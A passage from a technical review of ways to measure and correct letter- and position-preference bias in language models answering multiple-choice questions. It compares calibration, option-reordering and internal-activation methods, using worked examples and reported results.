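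Much of this advantage probably disappears on lettered questions. When Fei and colleagues replaced the labels "neutral" and "hate" with X and Y, random words from the tweets worked about as well as random English words. The letters A to D have no more connection with a test's vocabulary than X and Y do. Two of their other findings could still matter for lettered questions. Replacing "N/A" with even one random English word improved GPT-J's average score, and random strings about as long as the real inputs gave better estimates than short ones.

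### The average over real questions

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, dropped artificial inputs altogether. They averaged the model's scores over M real questions from the test and used the average as the prior:

prior(A) ≈ [p₁(A) + p₂(A) + … + p_M(A)] / M

If the correct answers are spread evenly over the labels, the content of the questions favours each label about equally, so any difference between the labels' average probabilities comes from the model's preference. The correction needs no answer key, and it needs no extra runs because the evaluator already computes these probabilities. When questions arrive in batches, the evaluator can update a running average, giving the n-th batch a weight of 1/n. About ten unlabelled questions were enough for good results.

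Zhou and colleagues tested two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on 13 language tasks with one worked example per class. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

| | No correction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |

On one test, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, batch calibration lowered the larger model's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4%. A variant multiplies the prior by an adjustable strength before subtracting it. Choosing that strength with labelled examples raised the smaller model's average from 74.3% to 75.3%.

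With two labels, all three methods move a single threshold. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) writes them as one rule, which predicts "positive" when the log-odds of that label (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) exceed the threshold. Without correction, the threshold is zero. Contextual calibration sets it to the log-odds for the empty input, domain-context calibration to the log-odds for random task words, and batch calibration to the average log-odds over the test questions. Moving the threshold helps only if the log-odds vary usefully with the input. In eight of the study's conditions, the log-odds carried no information about the input, and none of the methods could repair the predictions.

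Batch calibration also depends on the correct answers being spread fairly evenly across the options, because it treats any difference in the model's average probabilities as bias. Suppose A is correct on most questions of a two-option test, and an unbiased model gives A an average probability of 0.88. On a question where the model gives A 0.80 and B 0.20, the correction computes 0.80/0.88 = 0.91 for A and 0.20/0.12 = 1.67 for B, and the answer changes to B.

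*AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses batch calibration at partial strength, dividing by the prior raised to the power 0.75. It keeps a separate running average for each question and layout. The report warns that the correction lowers accuracy when the great majority of true answers share one label. Partial strength offers limited protection against this. In the example above, it gives 0.88 for A and 0.98 for B, so B still scores higher.

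### Logarithms and a balanced sample

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, avoid this problem by estimating the prior from a small sample in which every label is correct equally often. They take the logarithm of each label's probability on each sample question, average the logarithms for each label and subtract the averages from the model's scores on the rest of the test:

corrected score(A) = log p(A) − average of log p(A) over the sample

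Balancing the sample requires the correct answers to its questions, but not to the rest of the test. Across sample sizes from 20 to 1,000 questions, accuracy improved only marginally beyond 100.

Averaging logarithms can give a better estimate of a model's preference for an option than averaging probabilities. Suppose that the preference doubles the odds of A on a two-option test, and that without it the model would give the correct option a probability of 0.9. When A is correct, the odds of A rise from 9 to 18, a probability of 0.95. When B is correct, they rise from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of 0.18. The average probability of A over one question of each kind is 0.56, which corresponds to odds of only 1.3, so dividing by the average probabilities removes less than half of the preference (measured in logits). The average of log 18 and log 2/9 is log 2, exactly the preference, because one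 question favours A as strongly as the other favours B and the content cancels out. In a real sample the content cancels only approximately, and less well if the sample is unbalanced.

RBCorr and batch calibration are very similar. Bhatt and Ivanova implemented both with log-probabilities, so in their comparison the two methods differ mainly in which questions they average over. Ok and colleagues use a version that averages the probabilities and divides, as does *AnyJev Technical Report*.

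Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families on ten datasets, and drew 100 different samples for each correction. Four datasets had yes-or-no questions, and two asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other four were groups of MMLU subjects with lettered options. Bhatt and Ivanova measured bias as the total variation distance between the model's answers and an even split.

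On yes-or-no questions, the correction could raise accuracy substantially. Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.0% of questions about short stories correctly before correction and 87.9% after it, and its bias fell from 0.410 to 0.009. On simple arithmetic, its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 86.6%. Smaller models generally gained more than larger ones. But on MMLU, the correction changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version by less than one point. Bhatt and Ivanova argue that the correction is still worthwhile there because it rules out label preference as an explanation for a low score. Ok and colleagues found that prior correction mainly evens out which letters a model favours and removes almost no flips. RBCorr's estimates rarely carried over to another model, dataset or prompt, so a tester has to estimate them again for each one.

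### Why an empty prompt can mislead

In the same experiments, contextual calibration failed badly on lettered questions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with two worked examples in the prompt. Each cell shows accuracy in percent, followed by bias.

| MMLU group | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 52.5 / 0.13 | 42.5 / 0.53 | 52.1 / 0.14 | 51.8 / 0.06 |
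| Social science | 69.7 / 0.04 | 55.7 / 0.39 | 69.7 / 0.08 | 69.4 / 0.08 |
| STEM | 52.1 / 0.15 | 41.6 / 0.52 | 52.4 / 0.11 | 52.3 / 0.04 |
| Other | 68.3 / 0.08 | 58.8 / 0.34 | 67.6 / 0.09 | 68.0 / 0.07 |

Contextual calibration cut accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points, while the other two methods changed it by no more than a point. On all four groups, contextual calibration also introduced a far stronger bias than the one it was meant to remove. The instruction-tuned version of the model lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points of accuracy, but its bias also rose on all four groups.

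Contextual calibration did help on yes-or-no and entailment questions, where it raised the base model's accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points. On one entailment dataset, it added 11.7 points, compared with 5.4 for RBCorr and 4.3 for batch calibration. The base model was strongly biased toward certain options on those questions, so even a rough estimate of the bias could help. Its bias was mild on MMLU, where an inaccurate estimate could lower accuracy by more than an accurate one could raise it.

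The estimate can be inaccurate because an input meant to be empty may still carry meaning for the model. Zhou and colleagues show this with a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The empty prompt uses "N/A" for both the question and the sentence. Because the two texts are identical, the model favours "entailment", the label for a sentence that contains the answer. Contextual calibration treats this reasonable prediction as bias and penalises "entailment" on every real question. On this task, it lowered the smaller PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%. Using random words instead of "N/A" lowered accuracy to 65.6%, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that chance links between those words and the worked examples affected the predictions. Batch calibration raised accuracy to 82.5%.

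Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with a single content-free text, "N/A", biased its judgements of reviews toward "positive", which suggests that the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative. Longer strings of "N/A" made the bias worse, while random English words did not cause it. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that an even split of probability is the wrong target for some sets of labels. If the choices include "neutral" or "non-hate", that label is a reasonable prediction for a content-free text, and contextual calibration will then make the model choose it too rarely.

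The letters A to D have no such meanings, so the MMLU losses need another explanation. One possible cause is the worked examples, whose answers were C and B. Zhao and colleagues had found that GPT-3 tends to repeat answers from the examples, especially recent ones. This tendency may be much stronger on an empty question than on real ones, because an empty question contains nothing to favor a different answer. Dividing by the probabilities from the empty question would then push answers away from C and B. Bhatt and Ivanova did not test this explanation.

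It is also unclear what a content-free lettered question should look like. If the tester replaces the question with "N/A" but keeps the options, the model can still judge the options by their wording, as GPT-5.6 did on the legal items described earlier. If the tester removes the options too, the letters no longer label anything, and the model may treat them differently from letters in a real list.

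Instruction tuning may add to the problem. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families on 279 tasks. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it substantially worsened the bias of instruction-tuned models. Calibrating with random task words helped when the prompt had few or no worked examples, but mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that placeholders and jumbled words are too unlike the carefully written inputs used to tune these models.

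Their alternative takes the estimate from the worked examples in the prompt. The tester removes one example, asks the model to answer it using the others, and repeats this for each example. The tester then averages the probabilities among examples with the same correct label, and averages those results across labels, so that an uneven set of examples does not distort the estimate. With 8 or 16 examples, this leave-one-out calibration beat both older methods by a wide margin on performance and bias. Unlike batch calibration, it works without questions from the test, but it needs enough worked examples and an extra run for each.

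Contextual calibration also failed in a recent test on numbered rating scales. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate film reviews from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive", and then reversed the numbering. Ten recent commercial and open models changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of their ratings, and GPT-5.4 changed the fewest. In tests on smaller open models, neither contextual calibration nor PriDe, which estimates the prior by reordering the options, reduced such changes.

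### Changing the test instead of the answers

All of these corrections need output probabilities, which many commercial models do not return. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimates the model's preference for each position from its answers alone. It asks the model 1,000 times to pick from a list of random letter strings, with no question, and counts how often the model picks each position. It then places the correct answer to each test question at random, with the probability of each position inversely proportional to its count.

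Suppose a model picks the four answer positions with frequencies of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The inverses are 2, 5, 5 and 10, and dividing each by their sum, 22, gives 0.09, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.45. The position the model picks most often therefore holds the correct answer on 9% of questions, and the position it picks least often holds it on 45%.

SCOPE also replaces all the option letters with the same dash and tends to put the wrong option most similar in meaning to the correct one far from the correct one. Claude 3 Haiku picked that wrong option less often when the two were not adjacent, but its accuracy hardly changed.

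SCOPE does not change the model or its preference. A model that chooses the first position whenever it is unsure will still do so, but the correct answer will rarely be there. Because the procedure requires knowing the correct answer in advance, it cannot help someone who wants better answers from a model. It is meant to prevent a model from scoring well because its preferred position happens to match the answer key. The position of the correct answers can have a large effect on accuracy. When Jeong and colleagues put them only in positions that Claude 3 Haiku seldom chose, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3%.

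The SCOPE paper defines the lucky rate as the chance of answering correctly through place preference alone, and proves that under SCOPE it is at most 1/n for n options. In the example, it is 0.50 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.45, or about 0.18, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Ordinary random placement gives a lucky rate of 1/n for every model, however strongly it prefers one place. SCOPE instead penalises models for place preference, and penalises stronger preferences more.

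The penalty can become extreme. Jeong and colleagues report a lucky rate of 0.004 in one test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU. By their formula, any position that the model had picked at least 5% of the time would then hold the correct answer on at most 2% of questions. Two models with different preferences thus take noticeably different tests, which makes their scores harder to compare. The placement also depends on answers to prompts without content, and a model's preference on an empty prompt may not match its preference on a real question.

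Jeong and colleagues judge SCOPE mainly by consistency, asking each question five times. In their results table for 500 commonsense questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 337 correctly all five times without SCOPE and 398 with it. (Their text gives 96 and 104, which does not match the table.) The number it got wrong all five times also rose, from 34 to 59. The number it got right at least three times barely changed, from 419 to 417, so the model became more consistent but not more accurate.

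## Reordering the options to cancel or estimate the preference

Instead of using content-free prompts, a tester can repeat the real question with the options reordered. Over a balanced set of orders, each option appears under A equally often, so a preference for A helps no option more than another. This method doesn't require a placeholder, an answer key or an even spread of correct answers. It can also handle a preference that varies from question to question, but it requires extra runs of the model.

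*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) made an early case for this approach. It tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, and looked for the option orders that most helped or hurt the correct answer to each question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with the original orders, 71.7% with the worst and 94.6% with the best. On logic puzzles with three options, InstructGPT scored 64.0% with the original orders, 24.6% with the worst and 98.7% with the best. The best scores overstate what reordering can achieve, because a tester without the answer key cannot tell which order gives the right answer, and even a model that guesses will be right in some orders.

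They conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure between two or three leading options, because a preference for certain positions then decides the answer. When GPT-4 ranked the CommonsenseQA options, the correct one was in its top two on 95.1% of questions. When the prompt contained only those two options, its accuracy was 84.2%. About two-thirds of its errors were therefore wrong choices between two options that included the correct one. A small preference can do the most damage in these cases, and cancelling it could help most.

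### All orders, or only the rotations

The most thorough method, full permutation, puts the question to the model in every possible order. For each content, the tester averages the probability of whatever letter it had:

score(Saturn) = [p₁(Saturn) + p₂(Saturn) + … + p_N(Saturn)] / N

The content with the highest score is the answer. The answer cannot depend on the order in which the test printed the options, because every printed order leads to the same N prompts. But n options have n! orders, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1, so the method needs 24 runs for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten.

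Averaging over orders improves accuracy more when the model's answers depend more on the order. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) averaged over all 24 orders on several four-option tests. For the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.3% on RACE++, a reading test, and from 62.1% to 72.0% on CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading. For the 3-billion-parameter FlanT5, a Google model whose answers depended much less on the order, accuracy on RACE++ rose only from 86.7% to 87.3%.

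Cyclic averaging uses only the n rotations, so four options need four runs. Each option still appears once under each letter, and Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of n orders balanced in this way worked about as well. The guarantee is weaker than with averaging over all orders, because two printed orders lead to the same prompts only if one is a rotation of the other. The rotations also miss some effects of order. In the models that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders, about one in ten questions whose answer stayed the same across the rotations got a different answer on another balanced set of four orders.

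To see how averaging works, suppose a model has a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and a belief of 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y. Belief here is the probability the model would give each content if it had no letter preference. Multiplying prior by belief and rescaling gives the observed probabilities.

| Order | Prior × belief, A | Prior × belief, B | Observed A | Observed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X under A, Y under B | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
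| Y under A, X under B | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.778 | 0.222 |

The model answers A in both orders. X has probabilities of 0.609 and 0.222, which average 0.415, and Y has 0.391 and 0.778, which average 0.585. Averaging therefore picks Y, which is the more probable content once the preference for A is removed.

The averages are close but not equal to the beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6, because the preference multiplies the probabilities and averaging adds them. With three or more options, this can reverse the order of two nearly equal beliefs. For example, suppose the priors for A, B and C are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, and the beliefs for the contents that start there are 0.405, 0.395 and 0.200. The averages over the three rotations are 0.370 for the first content and 0.372 for the second, so the second ranks higher despite its lower belief. Averaging over all six orders cannot cause this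 reversal if the prior and the beliefs stay fixed, because each order can then be paired with one in which the two contents are swapped.

### Votes and cheaper averages

When a model returns only text, the tester can take a majority vote, choosing the content that the model picks in the most orders. A vote does not account for how close each decision was. In the two-option example, X and Y get one vote each. On the radiator question, where Phi-3-mini always answered A, all four kinds of energy would tie. Averaging the probabilities picks heat, the only answer that kept a substantial probability when it was not listed under A.

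A vote over a fixed set of orders returns the same content regardless of the order in which the test lists the options. Ok and colleagues point out that its flip rate is therefore zero by construction, whether or not the answers are right.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term "majority voting" but averages the probabilities. The paper evaluates this method on three small models and four tests, with at most 24 orders per question. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The largest gains came on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, where Llama 3.2 3B went from 48.9% to 83.7%. The same model gained only 1.4 points on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5% for Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, so averaging can also make a model consistently wrong.

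Much of the work in these runs is repetition. The question usually comes before the options, and the model's internal vectors for the question depend only on the text up to that point. Guda and colleagues compute these vectors once, store them and rerun only the options. For k orders, a question of Q tokens and options of O tokens in total, the share of tokens saved is

(k − 1) × Q / [k × (Q + O)]

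With 60 tokens in the question, 40 in the options and 24 orders, the saving is 57.5%. In the reported tests, it ranged from 36% to 55%. The saving is largest when a long passage precedes the options.

For models that return only text, Liusie and colleagues draw a random order of the options, collect one answer and repeat. As the number of draws grows, the share of answers that each option's text receives approaches its average over all possible orders, so a tester can stop after any number of draws. They also train small models to reproduce the averaged answers in a single run, which moves the extra computation from answering to training.

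### An order and its reverse

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, use just two orders. They ask the question once as printed and once with the contents reversed, then multiply the two probabilities of each content. With four options, the second content moves from B to C:

score(Saturn) = p(B, original order) × p(C, reversed order)

In the two-option example, X scores 0.609 × 0.222 = 0.135 and Y scores 0.391 × 0.778 = 0.304, so Y wins. Rescaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.31 and 0.69, which are more extreme than the beliefs because the product includes each belief twice. Taking the square root of each score before rescaling gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

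With more than two options, multiplying each answer's probabilities from the original and reversed orders cancels only some preferences. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so each answer receives the preference for its letter in one order plus the preference for its letter in the other. Reversing four options pairs A with D and B with C. The table applies this to four preferences that Ok and colleagues analyse, each given as amounts added to the letters' logits.

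| Preference | A | B | C | D | Sum for contents under A and D | Sum for contents under B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating letters | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A alone | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Combining results from the original and reversed orders cancels a preference that changes steadily from the first letter to the last, because each answer gains in one order what it loses in the other. A preference for the outer letters remains in full, since an answer at either end of the list is still at an end after the reversal. A preference for A alone is only partly removed and becomes a weaker preference for both outer letters.

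In the moons question, an extra 0.7 on A's logit put Jupiter ahead of Saturn. Reversing the order moves Jupiter to D, where it gets nothing extra. Jupiter's two logits then sum to 2.0 + 0.7 + 2.0 = 4.7 and Saturn's to 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, so Saturn wins. Taking the product halves Jupiter's advantage from 0.7 to 0.35 per order, just below Saturn's lead of 0.4. If Saturn had led by only 0.3, the answer would still have been wrong. Reversing an odd number of options also leaves the middle one in place, so any preference for the middle letter remains.

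Ok and colleagues checked this by adding known preferences to models' logits on MMLU questions. Front-to-back and alternating preferences did not change any of the product's answers. A preference for the outer options over the inner ones did not cancel, and it widened the placement range. The models' own preferences had parts that cancel and parts that do not. On four-option tests, about half of a typical preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained after the reversal.

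Wei and colleagues tested the product on GPT-3.5, the only one of their six models that returned probabilities. On each of six benchmarks, its accuracy was 2.3 to 4.6 points higher than the average for the two separate orders. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.8% and fell in only three of the 57 subjects. On MathQA, a set of five-option arithmetic problems, it rose from 12.8% to 16.1%, still below the 20% expected from guessing, so option order was not the model's main problem there.

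For models without probabilities, they proposed a two-step rule. The tester first finds the letter that the model chooses most often on the test. If the model chooses that letter in the original order, the tester uses its answer from the reversed order instead. Otherwise, the tester keeps the original answer. For GPT-3.5, the rule raised accuracy by 1.1 points on MMLU and 2.1 on HellaSwag, but lowered it by 5.3 on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. All six models lost accuracy on Winogrande.

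Wei and colleagues could not explain those losses, but the rule has a weakness with two options. If the model favours B and answers B in both orders, the rule replaces its original answer with the one from the reversed order, which is the option originally labelled A. The final answer still depends on the original order, but the bias now favours position A instead of B.

### How PriDe separates the preference from the content

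Multiplying a content's probabilities over all n rotations, instead of over an order and its reverse, cancels any fixed letter preference, because each content appears once under every letter and every product therefore includes the same n letter preferences. PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead combines the same probabilities for each letter, which cancels the effect of the contents and leaves the letter preference.

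The derivation starts from the assumption that an observed probability is a prior times a belief, rescaled. For the letter A in rotation s,

p_s(A) = prior(A) × belief(content under A in rotation s) / Z_s

where Z_s is the number that makes the probabilities of all the letters sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p_s(A) = log prior(A) + log belief(content under A in rotation s) − log Z_s

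The tester now averages this over the n rotations. The prior is the same in every rotation, so its term stays as it is. Each content stands under A exactly once, so the belief term becomes the average log belief over all the contents. B, C and D have the same average, because each content also stands under each of them once. Z_s belongs to the whole rotation, so its average is the same for every letter too. Together the last two terms form a constant:

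average of log p(A) = log prior(A) + constant

Applying the softmax to the letters' averages removes the constant and leaves the prior. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities and rescaling these means to sum to one.

In the two-option example, A has probabilities of 0.609 and 0.778 in the two orders, and the square root of their product is 0.688. B has 0.391 and 0.222, which give 0.295. Dividing 0.688 and 0.295 by their sum, 0.983, gives the prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The tester can then divide the probabilities from either order by this prior. In the original order, 0.609/0.7 = 0.870 and 0.391/0.3 = 1.304, which rescale to the beliefs of 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y. The reversed order gives the same beliefs.

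RBCorr averages logarithms over different questions, so the effects of the options' contents cancel only approximately. Here each letter has held exactly the same contents, so the estimate doesn't require knowing the correct answers or having them spread evenly across the letters.

### From a few questions to a whole test

A tester who rotates the options of every question has already paid for cyclic averaging and gains little from knowing the prior. PriDe saves work by estimating the prior on a small part of the test:

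1. Draw a random sample of the test questions, for example 5%.
2. Run the model on every rotation of each sampled question. Answer those questions by cyclic averaging, and compute a prior for each one.
3. Average these priors into one prior for the model.
4. Run the model once on each remaining question, divide the letter probabilities by the average prior and take the largest result.

The method needs 1 + α(n − 1) runs per question on average, where α is the share of questions sampled and n is the number of options. With four options and a 5% sample, that is 1.15 runs, compared with four for cyclic averaging.

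Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA with 20 models from 2023, covering the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families and gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives the average change from the uncorrected answers, in percentage points, for prompts with no worked examples. A negative change in RStd means that accuracy varied less with the letter of the correct answer.

| Method | Runs per question (4 / 5 options) | MMLU accuracy | ARC accuracy | ARC RStd | CommonsenseQA accuracy | CommonsenseQA RStd |
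|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 / 1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | −5.6 | +1.7 | −6.9 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 / 2.6 | +2.6 | +2.9 | −7.3 | +4.0 | −8.9 |
| PriDe, 80% sample | 3.4 / 4.2 | +4.1 | +4.9 | −8.5 | +6.6 | −10.7 |
| Cyclic averaging | 4 / 5 | +4.9 | +5.7 | −8.6 | +7.9 | −11.2 |

With 15–20% more computation, PriDe achieved roughly 60–65% of cyclic averaging's reduction in RStd on ARC and CommonsenseQA, but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy. Larger samples help mainly because they extend cyclic averaging to more questions. On MMLU, cyclic averaging gained 4.9 points, so using it on 40% of the questions should contribute about 2.0 points of the 2.6-point gain in the table. The other 0.6 points correspond to a gain of about one point on the questions that the model answered only once. The results for the 5% and 80% samples imply nearly the same gain on those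 questions.

With five worked examples in the prompt, the gains in accuracy from a 5% sample shrank to between 0.7 and 1.1 points. Zheng and colleagues also found that combining PriDe with averages over two or three randomly chosen rotations reduced bias more than those averages alone for the same amount of computation.

PriDe reduced bias on average, but not for every model. For llama-30B, PriDe with a 5% sample lowered RStd on MMLU from 8.5 to 3.6, close to the 3.2 of cyclic averaging. But for llama-2-70B, which had little bias to begin with, PriDe raised RStd from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC, while cyclic averaging lowered it to 2.5 on MMLU. As with contextual calibration, correcting with a slightly wrong estimate can do more harm than a mild preference.

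### Which answers change

PriDe left most answers unchanged in most models. On MMLU it changed 4.0% of answers for gpt-3.5-turbo, 11.8% for llama-30B and 50.0% for falcon-7B, whose accuracy was no better than guessing. Cyclic averaging changed more answers in every model, for example 15.1% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 24.6% for llama-30B.

For every model, more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the margin was often small. Among the answers that PriDe changed for llama-30B, 31% became right, 25% became wrong, and 43% moved from one wrong option to another. Accuracy on the whole test therefore rose by less than one percentage point, although nearly one answer in eight had changed.

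PriDe and cyclic averaging mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the leading letter had an average probability of 0.86 over all questions but only 0.46 on the questions where PriDe changed the answer. One would expect this, because dividing by a fixed prior can only overturn a lead smaller than the preference. On the questions where cyclic averaging changed the answer, the original average was 0.63, so comparing orders also changed some answers in which the model had seemed fairly confident.

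When an answer changed, the new one was usually the model's original second choice. This happened in about 95% of the changes for gpt-3.5-turbo, 90% for llama-2-70B and 75% for llama-30B, but in fewer than half for llama-2-7B, which had a much stronger letter preference. The overall pattern fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that option order matters most when two leading options are close.

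### When the model returns only text

PriDe needs a probability for every letter, which gpt-3.5-turbo did not return. Zheng and colleagues instead sampled 100 answers and used the share of each letter as its probability. This greatly increases the computation PriDe needs, because even a question asked in only one order requires 100 replies.

The shares are also imprecise. In 100 replies, a letter with a true probability of 0.5 will typically have a share between 0.45 and 0.55, and a letter with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing. A letter that never appears has an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so the tester must add a small amount to every count before averaging. A vote over several orders avoids this problem and needs far fewer replies, but it doesn't estimate the prior.

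### What PriDe takes for granted

PriDe assumes that reordering the options changes neither the model's belief about their contents nor its prior for the letters. It allows the prior to differ between questions, but assumes that one average prior is good enough for every question outside the sample.

With only two options, a tester cannot check whether the belief and the prior stay fixed when the options are reordered, because the two orders give two log-odds, and some combination of one prior and one belief always fits them exactly. With four options, the four rotations give 12 independent log-odds, and the model behind PriDe has only six adjustable values, three for the prior and three for the belief, so a tester can measure how well the model fits.

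Zheng and colleagues support using one average prior by reporting that estimates from 2% of the test were close to those from 20%, and that priors carried over reasonably well between subject areas. The close match shows that a small sample is enough to find the average, but the priors for individual questions may still be far from it.

The results of Liusie and colleagues suggest that many are not. Besides averaging over all orders, they tried multiplying each letter's probability by a fixed number, the same for every question, so that all letters had the same average probability over all questions and orders. They measured sensitivity as the average divergence between a question's answer probabilities in two different orders. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent, followed by sensitivity.

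| Model and test | No correction | One prior for all questions | All orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, RACE++ | 61.2 / 0.67 | 61.9 / 0.58 | 68.3 / 0 |
| Llama 2 13B chat, CosmosQA | 68.1 / 0.51 | 68.7 / 0.45 | 75.0 / 0 |
| FlanT5 11B, ARC-Challenge | 76.7 / 0.21 | 76.8 / 0.20 | 77.9 / 0 |
| FlanT5 11B, more coherent of two summaries | 61.6 / 0.42 | 67.2 / 0.16 | 68.9 / 0 |

If a fixed letter preference explained the effect of order, dividing by the right prior would bring sensitivity close to zero. On the four-option tests, it left at least 85% of the sensitivity and barely changed accuracy. But when the model chose between two summaries, dividing by the prior removed more than half of the sensitivity and achieved most of the gain in accuracy.

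Guda and colleagues found a similar split with PriDe itself. Averaged over their models and tests, it lowered RStd by 24% but nearly tripled how much the probability of the same option content varied across orders, measured as variance. This fits the finding by Ok and colleagues that prior correction removes almost no flips. If PriDe's assumptions about belief and prior held, dividing each question's probabilities by that question's own prior would make the answers agree in every order, apart from ties. The comparison by Ok and colleagues does not separate errors in the estimated prior from preferences that vary between questions or change with the order.

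## Changing the model's internal activations or weights

Prior correction and reordering leave the model unchanged and work on its output. Some researchers object that the output already combines the model's assessment of the options with its bias toward a letter or position, so the tester has to work out how much each contributed. They would rather find where the bias enters the network and remove it there.

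*Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives two practical reasons to change the model internally. First, reordering the options requires several runs per question, while an internal change requires only one. Second, adjusting the output is less flexible. A prior over four letters has only three free values, while the vectors inside the model have thousands, and later layers can respond to a change in those vectors differently for each question. An internal change also affects everything the model writes, so the tester does not have to read the answer from letter probabilities. The main drawback is that the tester needs access to the model's activations or weights, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

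### How the model gets from content to letter

Removing a preference without harming the answers is easier if the model judges the options in one place and picks up the preference in another. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for where the model judges the options. An attention head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for each earlier position, and it copies more information from positions whose keys better match the query. In some heads, the query at the end of the prompt best matches the key at the line break after the correct option. Tulchinskii and colleagues call these select-and-copy heads. The line break comes after the option's text, so its vector can summarise the whole option.

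They turned the match into a score for each option, the dot product of the two vectors:

score(option) = query at the last token · key at the line break after the option

The score leaves out the usual adjustment for the distance between two positions. The tester takes the option with the highest score in one chosen head as the answer and ignores the letter the model would have produced.

When the task was simply to find a given English word among four options, each of the 20 best heads in Llama 3.1 8B was right at least 99.5% of the time. For real tests, Tulchinskii and colleagues used 5% of the questions and their correct answers to pick the best head. The table shows percent accuracy on the remaining questions. Every prompt also included two extra options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know".

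| Model and method | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, output letter | 59.1 | 80.7 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best head | 62.5 | 84.2 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, output letter | 72.9 | 88.9 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best head | 75.9 | 91.3 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, output letter | 75.3 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, best head | 74.5 | 87.6 | 82.1 |

The gains on HellaSwag fit the earlier results on symbol binding. The 8-billion-parameter model had information about which continuation was right but often failed to give the matching letter. Zeroing the output of all this model's select-and-copy heads lowered its accuracy nearly to chance, so it depends on them to answer lettered questions.

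The most reliable of these heads were in layers 12 to 21 of the model's 32. Olmo also has 32 layers but selects the letter later, mainly in layer 24, the layer Wiegreffe and colleagues identified. These findings suggest that a model selects an option's content in its middle layers and then converts it to a letter, although they come from different models. A preference introduced during the conversion would leave the earlier selection unchanged. But the two steps are not fully separate. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that the heads' own scores sometimes favoured certain options, partly matching the whole model's bias.

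### Masking parts that always push the same way

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for attention heads and feed-forward vectors that favour the same label on every question. A feed-forward block adds up many fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Multiplying one of these vectors by the output matrix shows how much the vector raises or lowers each label's logit.

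Two sources of a preference for A on ARC questions were found in Llama 2 7B. The feed-forward vectors together favoured the letter A even without any input. One attention head favoured the first option, regardless of which option was correct or how the options were ordered. The standard prompt labels the first option A, so both effects favour the same answer.

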